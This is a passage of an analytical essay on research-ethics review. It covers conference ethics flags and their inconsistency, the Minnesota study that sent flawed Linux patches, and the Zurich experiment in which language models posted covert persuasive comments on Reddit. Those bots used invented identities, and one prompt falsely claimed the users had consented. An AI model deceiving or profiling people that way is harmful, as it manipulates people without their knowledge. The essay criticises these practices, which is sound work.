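Authors can then reply to the ethics reviews. At NeurIPS in 2021, they received these reviews only after seeing their scores from the ordinary reviewers, and they replied to 140 of the 452 (31%).

The area chair considers all the reviews and refers the most serious cases to the program chairs, who can accept a paper, reject it, or accept it on condition that the authors make specified changes. Liu and colleagues point out that at NeurIPS in 2021, only conditionally accepted papers were checked before final acceptance to see whether they followed the ethics reviewers' recommendations, so other authors could leave their papers unchanged.

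### How reviewers handle possible misuse

NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* distinguishes harmful applications that are incidental to a paper from those that are central to it. If the application is incidental, the authors should replace it, for example by classifying birds instead of ethnic groups, but still mention the possible misuse. If it is central, as in reconstructing someone's face from their voice, reviewers should ask whether the scientific merit outweighs the harm.

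When a paper presents a general method of classifying images, replacing its photographs of faces with photographs of birds removes an advertisement for ethnic profiling, but anyone with labelled photographs of faces can still use the method on them. The researchers who photographed students in Dalian could not have made this replacement, because their paper was about ethnicity.

ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* includes a sample review of software that could reveal which people are LGBTQIA or wrongly label others as such. The sample reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and writes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data or code. Wang and Kosinski withheld their classifier of sexual orientation, but a master's student rebuilt much of it from the paper.

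The ACL document is unclear on whether ethics reviewers should consider misuse. Its advice to ethics chairs limits their role to ethical issues "in the execution of the research", but its advice to reviewers lists failing to consider harmful applications as an issue to raise. A chair who strictly followed the advice to chairs would drop many of the concerns that reviewers are told to raise.

### What became of the flagged papers

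The chairs of several conferences have published figures, though not always for the same things:

| Conference | Papers flagged | Papers given ethics review | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Unknown | 13 | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 of 9,122 | 250 | 1 rejected, 8 conditionally accepted |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 of 1,967 | 113 | Ethics chairs recommended 4 rejections and 15 conditional acceptances |
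| NeurIPS 2022 | 474 or 500 of 10,858 | Unknown | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for 4 dataset papers |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | At least 20 in detail | 5 conditionally accepted |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 of 13,321 | Unknown | Unknown |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 75 selected | Ethics committee recommended 4 rejections and found major issues in 27 papers |

NeurIPS selected papers for ethics review differently in 2020 and 2021, so the two years are not comparable, even though the conference seems to have been much stricter in 2020. That year, only flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to the ethics reviewers, according to the program chairs, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). In 2021 the conference aimed to review every flagged paper, including those that would be rejected anyway. About 42 of the flagged papers (16%) were eventually accepted.

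All eight papers that NeurIPS conditionally accepted in 2021 met their conditions. The program chairs rejected one other paper because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes in time for the final version. A separate datasets track, which joined the ethics review late, rejected one of its ten flagged papers partly for ethical reasons.

The acceptance rate was 16% for flagged papers and 25.6% for all submissions. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them, so the difference does not show that the flags caused the rejections.

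NAACL's ethics chairs made recommendations on 30 papers that still had a chance of acceptance, across three tracks. *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports only seven conditional acceptances. Six of those papers were eventually accepted and one was rejected. Some of the other papers probably failed for scientific reasons or belonged to the smaller tracks. Most of the conditions concerned the treatment of human subjects, approval by an institutional review board, or websites' terms of service. These conditions address how the research was conducted, whereas NeurIPS reviewers in 2021 most often flagged inappropriate applications.

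ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) also follows papers after their ethics reviews. ACL authors get reviews from a shared service and then decide whether to submit the paper to a particular conference. Of the four papers that the ethics committee wanted to reject, authors submitted one, and the conference rejected it. Of 26 papers with serious issues (also given as 27 in the report), authors submitted seven and the conference accepted three, all of which the senior area chairs had supported after hearing from the authors. The report does not cover what happened to the 19 papers that were not submitted.

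### Two counts for 2022

NeurIPS has published conflicting counts of the papers flagged for ethics review in 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reported 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, a total of 500. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) reported 362 and 112, a total of 474, and did not explain the difference.

The discrepancy affects one of the 2023 chairs' conclusions. They were "heartened" that fewer dataset papers had been flagged than the year before, and thought researchers were taking ethics more seriously. By their count the number fell from 112 to 107, but by the earlier count it rose from 81 to 107. The share of submissions flagged fell to 11% either way, from 25% by the chairs' count or 18% by the earlier one, because submissions to that track had more than doubled.

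The chairs also reported that flags for discrimination and bias had risen from 13.0% of flagged main-track papers in 2022 to 33.7% in 2023. The 2023 figure should be 30.9% (122 of 395), as they seem to have divided the 2023 count by the 2022 total. Some of the increase may come from a new rule that made reviewers name at least one area of concern, since many had named none in 2022.

### Would another committee flag the same paper?

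In 2021 NeurIPS tested the consistency of its reviews by having two independent committees review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
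| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

Suppose the second committee had scattered its 22 flags at random. Each would have had a 23 in 882 chance of landing on a paper that the first committee had flagged, so the expected overlap is:

22 × 23 ÷ 882 ≈ 0.6 papers

Three is about five times that number, so the flags were not purely random. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about 13% of the time.

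The committees gave the same answer on 843 of the 882 papers, or 95.6%, which sounds excellent. Almost all of this agreement is about papers that neither committee flagged, and two committees that rarely flag anything will agree on most papers by accident. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. By chance, both committees would flag a paper 0.07% of the time and both would pass it 94.96% of the time, so the expected agreement is 95.03%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the committees achieved:

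(0.9558 − 0.9503) ÷ (1 − 0.9503) ≈ 0.11

This is very low, though the exact value is uncertain because it depends on only three papers. Kappa would have been 0.02 with one shared paper and 0.20 with five. At any of these values, whether a paper gets an ethics review depends heavily on who happens to read it.

The ethics reviewers agreed with one another more often. In 61% of the papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer saw no ethical issue, and in 42% of those cases the other disagreed. Both reviewers therefore saw no issue in about 35% of the papers, both saw an issue in 39%, and they split on 26%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.49. Kappa tends to be lower for rare events, so the two values are not strictly comparable, but flagging looks like the weaker part of the process.

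Reviewers also flagged many papers by mistake. Some NeurIPS reviewers used flags to complain about badly presented results. In 2022, NeurIPS reviewers ticked no category for 115 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track. The ethics chairs read those 115 papers and found no apparent issue in 103 of them. In the datasets track, 50 of 81 flagged papers had no apparent issue. At ACL's reviewing service, a "huge majority" of flagged papers came with no reason or with an entry such as "None" (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024, *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*).

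Better instructions could prevent many of these mistakes. For instance, a review form can require an explanation for each flag. Getting reviewers to notice problems they miss is much harder, especially since they already have to check the science.

### Searching for withdrawn datasets and biometric papers

Late in the 2021 review, the NeurIPS chairs searched the submissions for papers that reviewers should have flagged but had not. In one search, they looked for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, including Duke MTMC (videos of people on a university campus), MS-Celeb-1M (a Microsoft collection of celebrities' faces) and Tiny Images (79 million small web images). In another, they looked for papers on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. Both searches found papers that reviewers had missed, and the 2022 chairs ran similar searches for terms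 such as "facial recognition".

Searching for withdrawn datasets is a promising way to screen papers because nobody has to predict how a technology will be used. Under its 2026 rules, NeurIPS tells authors not to use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them, and keeps a list of such datasets. A program can check every submission against the list in minutes, and a chair can then read the few papers it finds. This search treats all authors alike, while flagging by reviewers depends on who reviews the paper.

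The rule also reduces the value of the copies that stay online after a dataset is withdrawn. Someone can still train a classifier on Duke MTMC, but will find it harder to publish the result at a leading conference.

A search can miss a renamed copy of a withdrawn image dataset, or a network pretrained on it. The search for biometric papers is less precise still. Searching for a word such as "surveillance" will turn up papers that criticize it as well as papers that help build it, and authors can avoid the word. Bengio and colleagues recommended more systematic searches early in the review, when there would be time to read the papers carefully.

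### Do authors change their research after a flag?

ICLR publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so outsiders can see what happens to a flagged paper after it is rejected. For *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and more than 185,000 reviews. They found 2,498 papers with an ethics flag. The number of flagged papers per year rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026.

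ICLR had rejected 1,857 of these papers or their authors had withdrawn them. To find later versions, the team searched a large index of scientific papers by title, author and key terms, because authors often change a paper's title and co-authors. They read the 601 best matches and concluded that 446 were genuine resubmissions. For each one, they located the ethical concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and recorded what had changed:

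| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or experiments | 5 | 1.1% |

In the first two groups, which made up 370 papers (83% of the total), the authors had not changed the methods or procedures that the reviewer criticised. In the other 76 papers, they had made changes such as removing information that identified people, obtaining IRB approval, restricting access to data or adding a safety test.

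Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. They found that authors often promised changes while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those changes out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. The team chose the 25 papers to cover a range of outcomes, so the sample cannot show how often authors break such promises.

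Three of the 25 authors invited to an interview agreed. One said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared them to a "coin flip". The third called review an "editorial process" and said the main criticism had been about presentation, although that author's team had also recruited 5,000 people to relabel its data. Three volunteers cannot represent ICLR's authors, but the coin-flip remark is reasonable given the NeurIPS experiment.

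### What the 83% leaves out

Nishi and colleagues traced only 24% of the flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or authors had withdrawn. The flag may have led some authors to abandon their projects, which would be its largest possible effect, but the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect this. They also did not study flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes to secure their places.

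The study has no comparison group of unflagged papers. Researchers whose papers are rejected may rarely change their methods, whatever the reviewers criticise, because new experiments take time and money. In that case, the 83% would be weak evidence about ethics in particular. Some of the 76 groups that changed their methods might also have done so without a flag. A better test would compare flagged papers with unflagged ones that have similar topics and scores.

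Another difficulty is that many flags are unfounded. At NeurIPS in 2021, both reviewers saw no issue in about 35% of the papers with two ethics reviews. If the same share of the 446 resubmissions had nothing to fix, about 290 had a real problem. The 76 with substantial changes would then be 26% of those, rather than 17% of all resubmissions, but still a small minority.

The 153 changes in wording are also harder to judge than the 83% suggests. Ethics reviewers often ask only for a discussion of the risks, so authors who add one have done what the reviewers asked. If these changes count as responses, about half of the authors responded. Nishi and colleagues are right that a new paragraph does not make a dangerous method safer, but that is partly a criticism of what reviewers ask for.

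Despite these problems, the study is good evidence that ethics flags seldom lead to visible changes in the methods of papers that reappear, but much weaker evidence about why.

### Should a flag follow a paper to the next conference?

A rejected author can currently submit the same paper to another conference, where reviewers may not notice the ethical problem. At NeurIPS in 2021, a second committee had only about a one in eight chance of flagging a paper that the first had flagged. Nishi and colleagues therefore propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about any earlier ethics flag, including the kind of concern and whether they changed the research or disputed the criticism. The conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to look at the concern. The ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not see the earlier reviews, scores or manuscript.

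That separation matters because NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, which could reveal the authors' names. A reviewer who knew another conference had rejected a paper might also judge its science more harshly.

The proposal would correct a weakness, but it would also make careless flags last longer. An author could face questions at several conferences because one reviewer mistakenly marked a complaint about a graph as an ethics concern. It would be fairer to carry over only concerns that an ethics reviewer has confirmed, and to drop a concern once a second ethics reviewer is satisfied. Conferences would then need to give every flagged paper an ethics review, including those that will be rejected on scientific grounds.

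Enforcement would be difficult too. Anyone can check ICLR's public reviews, but NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected paper's reviews only if its authors agree. Unless the conferences shared their records, authors who didn't disclose would have an advantage over those who did. Requiring disclosure would also have no effect on people who post a preprint and never resubmit it.

Nishi and colleagues would also like conferences to review ethics before the research is finished, as a condition for submitting the full paper later. Reviewers could then influence how researchers collect data, which usually cannot be changed by the time the paper is submitted. But two early reviews for each of the 9,122 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2021 would have meant more than 18,000 ethics reviews, compared with the 452 the conference counted.

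NAACL's program chairs also wanted earlier review, but thought a conference was the wrong body to do it. They wanted universities' IRBs to take over most of the work, with legal departments checking websites' terms of service. For researchers without an IRB, they suggested a standing board at the ACL. IRB review would suit complaints about consent, but it would deal with misuse less well than conference review does, because under US rules IRBs should not consider the long-range effects of applying the research.

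### Education or a gate

The NeurIPS chairs said in 2021 that ethics reviews were "educational, not prohibitive" and that they did not aim to police submissions, so they gave ethics reviews even to papers likely to be rejected. NAACL's ethics chairs did the same. They thought it made no sense to class papers as wholly ethical or unethical, and that a punitive process would be counterproductive.

Conferences have good reasons for this caution. Flags were so inconsistent in 2021 that freely rejecting flagged papers would have punished some authors for bad luck. Standards also differ between countries, and some researchers have no IRB to consult. *The Ethics Board* accepts that some reasons for rejecting a paper are legitimate, such as a breach of professional ethics, but warns of a "fine line" between rejecting papers for those reasons and rejecting them because people dislike their questions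 or results. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a conference has crossed that line. Liu and colleagues could read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from NeurIPS 2021, but the reviews of another 215 rejected papers were not public.

Education alone has had little measurable effect. Some authors told the NeurIPS chairs that the reviews had helped them, but authors did not reply to most ethics reviews in 2021, and most of the resubmissions that Nishi and colleagues traced used the same methods as before. Conditional acceptance has a better record. All eight conditionally accepted papers at NeurIPS in 2021 and six of the seven at NAACL were eventually accepted. The numbers are small and some conditions required only a clearer explanation, but authors evidently cooperate when they are close to acceptance.

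A strict rule can also lead authors to comply without much thought. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, began requiring an ethics section in 2025. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Some of the 20 security researchers they interviewed warned that too much regulation would lead authors to have a language model write the section.

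In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as "not a disciplinary or punitive process" and reserves rejection for rare, gross violations of its code of ethics. In the past, it gave rejected authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Its 2026 instructions to reviewers are stricter and let reviewers give a paper the lowest score for "unaddressed ethical considerations" without involving an ethics reviewer. NeurIPS can also investigate a paper after the conference and revoke its publication.

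The code prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity, but only "strongly discourages" work that could be used to deny people rights such as privacy, liberty or freedom of religion. A paper presenting a new ethnicity classifier could therefore be rejected, or an area chair could accept it after asking for a better discussion of the risks. The outcome would depend on whether somebody raised the issue and how seriously the chairs took it.

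Alikhani and Prabhakaran tell reviewers that a high-stakes subject, such as predicting criminality, does not by itself require an ethics review if the authors have taken the necessary precautions and described them. If a paper like Chen and colleagues' were submitted to a language conference today, a reviewer could tick a box to flag its use of defendants' surnames, and the chairs could make removing them a condition of acceptance. Lawmakers and judges decide whether courts should consult such software, and they may never hear what the reviewers thought.

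## Experiments on people who had not agreed: Linux and Reddit

Conferences review papers after the experiments are over, which is too late to protect the people involved. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the developers who maintain Linux, to see whether they would catch it. From late 2024, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on Reddit without disclosing this. Neither group got consent from the people it was testing. An ethics body considered each study, but Minnesota's decided that the rules on human subjects did not apply, and Zurich's gave advice that the researchers did not follow.

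### Flawed patches for Linux

Linux is an operating system that runs many of the world's servers and phones. Outsiders can propose a change to its core, the kernel, by emailing a "patch", and developers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu tested whether someone could slip a security flaw past the maintainers in a patch that seemed to fix a minor problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *Banned UMN Researchers Apologize to Linux Community*, they ran the experiment in August 2020 using anonymous email addresses.

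Their paper went to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading computer security conference. The program committee of IEEE S&P (2021) later wrote that the four reviewers' scores had put the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member had briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern in a review, but nobody took it up. The committee did not discuss the paper at its online meeting because all the reviewers wanted to accept it.

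Wu and Lu tweeted the abstract in November 2020, and several people objected that the study had experimented on the maintainers. The program chairs asked the authors to consult their university's institutional review board (IRB). The IRB found that the study was not human-subjects research and was therefore outside its jurisdiction, and the conference kept the paper.

The IRB's finding is surprising, since the researchers had written to real people and studied how they responded. The board may have seen the study as one of a review process rather than of the maintainers themselves. The program committee later read the documents and concluded that the researchers had also told the board too little about the experiment. The chairs admitted that sending the researchers to the IRB at that stage had been a mistake, because a board should decide before an experiment starts.

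### The ban

Nothing more happened until April 2021, when the same research group sent the maintainers patches from another project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, called them "obviously-incorrect patches" and banned the whole university from contributing, according to Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*. People believed these patches were also part of an experiment on maintainers, but IEEE S&P described that project as unrelated to the paper.

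The ban therefore rested partly on a misunderstanding, and it also punished people at Minnesota who were not involved in either project, but it did prompt the university and the researchers to respond. In its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), the computer science department said that it had learned the details that day, had immediately suspended this line of research and would investigate how the university had approved it. Within days the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which represents the kernel developers, set conditions for lifting the ban (TechRadar, *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*), and the researchers then apologised. In May the department called the project "inappropriately designed" and apologised for the extra work it had caused.

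### What the program committee found

The public argument also led the S&P program committee to investigate the paper properly, which took more than 170 recorded exchanges between its members. They were troubled by the deception, the failure to debrief the maintainers, and the risk of introducing bugs into software that many people depend on. They judged the study against the Menlo Report, a 2012 American guide to ethics in computing research, and decided that the study fell short on consent and on balancing risks against benefits. The committee thought a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have produced equal or better science with much less potential for harm.

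A warning would have put the maintainers on their guard, so Wu and Lu had a real reason for secrecy. But they could have asked the project's leaders for permission without telling each maintainer. When companies hire people to test their security, a manager often agrees to the test without telling the staff.

The committee also found that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. The researchers had sent five patches. One was unrelated to the paper and sent by accident, and another was a valid improvement, which the maintainers accepted. The maintainers did not accept any of the three flawed patches, though not necessarily because they had spotted the flaws. Three patches are far too few to measure how often maintainers accept flawed ones. If they accepted half, they would still turn down three in a row one time in eight. The committee called the paper's account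 of the patches ambiguous and in places misleading.

So people could object to the study's validity as well as its conduct. Four reviewers who approved the paper had missed the validity problem, but they could hardly have found it there, because the authors described what had happened to each patch in separate documents.

The authors withdrew the paper while the chairs were preparing a vote on whether to retract it. For 2022, the conference created a standing ethics committee that could reject a paper whatever its technical merit. Reviewers got a box to tick if they had an ethical concern, and every marked paper would go to that committee, even if an IRB had approved the research. This would make a brief remark like the one in 2020 harder to overlook, as long as the reviewer ticked the box.

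### AI comments on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". The forum had 3.8 million users when the journalist Vivian Ho (2025) reported on the Zurich experiment.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, counted 1,532 comments in the archive that the forum's moderators later released, and described how the system worked. For each post, language models wrote sixteen possible replies. Another model compared them in a tournament, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. The researchers said they checked every comment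 by hand to make sure it was not harmful.

To personalise some replies, the researchers first had a language model read the user's posting history and guess the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for this step, which falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

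The draft paper reported an 18% success rate for the personalised comments, as The Decoder noted. The 137 deltas across all 1,783 comments amount to only 7.7%, so either the other kinds of comment did far worse or the draft left many comments out of its count. A delta is also weak evidence of persuasion, because it records what someone was willing to concede during an argument, and nobody checked whether they still held the new opinion a month later. In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, Alpert and Adams (2025) also criticised the study for not controlling for other bots, trolls and deleted posts.

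The bots adopted invented identities, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the archived comments included a first-person identity claim, and that 67% included either such a claim or a reference to the identity of the person being answered. These figures include harmless claims, such as working in the technology industry. A language model labelled the comments, and the two researchers found no systematic errors when they checked a sample of 100.

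### Advice that would have stopped the study

The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had considered the plan in April 2024, seven months before the first comment. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the application covered four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, only one of which involved bots. The committee called the bot study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

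The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers could not have run this experiment if they had followed the committee's last piece of advice. The committee had in effect told them not to do it, but the university describes the committee's opinions as "recommendations that are not legally binding". The researchers later told the moderators that the IRB had approved the study and gave them an approval number.

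The researchers also changed the design. According to the moderators, they switched from the arguments based on people's values that the committee had considered to personalised ones, without consulting it again. A committee that can only advise may not learn of such a change until someone complains.

### The moderators' complaint

The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking them. The moderators complained to the university, and on 26 April they told the forum's users. They wrote in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that they would have refused permission if asked. They wanted the university to apologise publicly, review how it had approved the study, require researchers to get moderators'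 permission in future and do what it could to prevent publication.

By then the faculty's ethics commission had replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator and would apply stricter scrutiny, including coordinating with online communities before experiments. It said it had no legal power to block publication. The university argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project "yields important insights" and the risks were minimal.

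Outside researchers were much harsher. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the research team. Within days of the moderators' post, the university told 404 Media that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish. The legal threat and the publicity probably influenced this decision more than the formal warning, which had not stopped them from sharing a draft.

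The university then distanced itself from the work. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, so responsibility lay with the researchers (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). It also said that no Zurich researcher or student was working on the project at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner was unsure whether to investigate the university or the individuals. The university promised an internal investigation but does not seem to have published the outcome.

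### Did the researchers need to deceive anyone?

The best argument for the Zurich study is that people behave differently when they know they are arguing with a machine, and society needs to know how persuasive covert bots are. Ethics committees allow some deception for reasons like this, but participants usually know they are in a study and learn its true purpose at the end. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in research is a service, so people must hear about even low risks.

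Other researchers have since produced better evidence without experimenting on unsuspecting forum users. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, even tested covert persuasion, giving some of the 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation.

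These experiments address a slightly different question, because none took place on a public forum where people assume they are talking to humans. But they cover most of what made the subject important, and they measured attitudes more carefully than a count of deltas can. The moderators had made a similar point about OpenAI, which tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's old discussions.

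### What security conferences require in 2026

Most leading security conferences now have ethics rules, and some are much stricter than others. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, compared the 2026 rules of six conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject papers that do not comply. These are the rules at USENIX Security and S&P:

| Item | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P |
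|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required |
| Analysis of everyone affected | Required | Not required |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional or encouraged |
| Measures to reduce harm | Required | Conditional or encouraged |
| Discussion of misuse | Conditional or encouraged | Not required |
| Details of any ethics board review | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged |
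| Disclosure of security flaws to those who can fix them | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged |

At USENIX Security, authors must add an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". Every author must individually confirm the submission terms, and the authors must attest that they believe their research was done ethically and that their plans after publication are ethical too. The chairs can reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly named. Reviewers assess the ethics of every submission, whether or not anyone has flagged a concern.

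The appendix should normally contain a stakeholder analysis listing everyone the research might affect, including companies, society at large and the research team itself. The guideline quoted in Li (2026), *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2*, requires authors to describe the effects of both the research procedures and publication, "now and in the future". This scope is much broader than that of an American IRB. If authors cannot reduce a harm, they must list it as unresolved.

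Such a list for the Linux study would include the maintainers, who spent time on worthless patches, and everyone whose computer might have run a flawed kernel. It should also include the researchers' colleagues at Minnesota, who lost the right to contribute. Few people would have thought of these colleagues in August 2020. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) has worked examples to help authors identify people they might overlook.

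The rule on disclosing flaws protects a product's users, not the subjects of an experiment. Researchers who find a weakness in a product tell its maker before they publish, so that the maker can fix it. Doing this does not replace telling the subjects of an experiment what was done to them.

### What authors wrote before the rules

Happe and Cito also audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that presented AI agents for attacking computer systems. Such agents are meant for testing defences, but a criminal could point one at somebody else's network. Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules. This is what they reported:

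| Content of the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | 37% |
| Ethics discussed only in other parts of the paper | 31% |
| Precautions to keep the experiment itself safe | 91% |
| Possible misuse | 57% |
| Both benefits and harms | 44% |
| Explicit weighing of the two, with a decision | 7% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |

Nearly all the authors described how they kept their own laboratory safe, but few described doing anything to protect outsiders. Of the 31 papers that mentioned misuse, 24 reported no concrete measure against it. Nine papers did not mention ethics review, although they involved people or outside systems in ways that might have warranted it.

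The audit covers only what authors wrote, and some may have taken precautions they did not report. Even so, the pattern resembles that in the NeurIPS impact statements, where authors named dangers far more often than they addressed them. Peer review did not clearly help. The 19 papers that Happe and Cito found only as preprints discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as the 35 from a database of published work, though with such small samples the difference could be due to chance.

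Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms. They would prefer conferences to ask authors what concrete steps prevent the harm and which harms they have decided to accept.

### Binding rules and advice

The Zurich committee identified the main problems at the right time, but its advice failed because the researchers faced no penalty for ignoring it. If the committee had been able to refuse approval, a researcher employed by the university would have had to redesign the study or risk being disciplined. Even that might not have been enough, since the lead researcher left the university before the experiment began. Reddit's rules applied to everyone who used the site, and Reddit removed some of the researchers' accounts during the experiment, though it did not realise what the accounts were for.

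The University of Minnesota's review board had binding powers, but they made no difference because nobody consulted the board beforehand, and it then decided that the study was outside its remit. A binding rule works only if it covers the experiment and someone applies it in time.

A conference could not have saved the Linux maintainers any trouble in 2020 by rejecting the paper, because the researchers had sent the patches before submitting it. The threat of rejection can still deter other groups, who now know that reviewers will ask about the people they tested. Advice would be a weaker deterrent, especially for doctoral students who need publications. The threat matters less to researchers who would be content with a preprint and some newspaper coverage. Researchers can also write a plausible stakeholder analysis after the experiment, so a conference could ask for a dated ethics decision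 or a plan registered before the experiment.

The moderators wanted the Zurich results suppressed, arguing that publication would encourage other researchers to intrude on online communities. The university's reply about proportionality has some force, because withholding a finding does not help the people the researchers have already deceived. But little was lost by withholding the results, since the evidence was weak and better experiments were possible. The choice would have been hard if the study had been sound and there had been no other way to get its result.

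Not much was suppressed, either. The researchers took their draft offline, but Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy and linked to it. Jaidka and Ahmed have published an analysis of the bots' comments, which they defend by arguing that ignoring such episodes does not reduce the risk. The original researchers mainly gave up credit for a journal article, and they had kept their names secret anyway.

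The experiment's effects on the forum are harder to undo. Users had confided in, argued with and sometimes been persuaded by bots posing as people, and those who never saw the moderators' post may still believe those people were real. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to humans. Banning the accounts cannot restore that trust, because the bots had posted for four months before the moderators heard about them.

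## Holding back methods and models: bird flu, drug design and language models

In 2011, two groups of virologists had bird flu results that were more worth publishing than the Zurich team's, but an American advisory board asked them to leave out their methods in case someone used them to do harm. Since then, a drug-design company has withheld toxic molecules that its software generated, and AI developers have withheld language models, which are programs that write by predicting the next piece of text.

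### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. About 60% of the people known to have caught it by early 2012 had died, though mild cases may have gone unnoticed. Virologists wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a pandemic. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and a Japanese-American group led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka each produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu affects in some of the same ways as people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

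The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of independent experts, to assess them. On 30 November 2011 the board asked *Science* to delete the methods and specific mutations, according to a statement by the journal's editor in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. Fouchier had already described the research at a conference in September. In December the government made the request to both journals. *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, called the move unprecedented.

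The board wanted the journals to publish the general finding so that health officials could prepare, but to omit the details that would let a terrorist or a hostile government repeat the experiments. According to Butler and Ledford in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, the board was also worried about accidents, since a virus could escape from any of the extra laboratories that might take up this research once the full papers were out. Omitting the methods would have done less to prevent an accidental release, because other laboratories already knew that such viruses were possible.

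The board could only advise the government, and the government could only ask the journals. The official statements reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) document most of the decisions that followed:

| Date | Who decided | Decision | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
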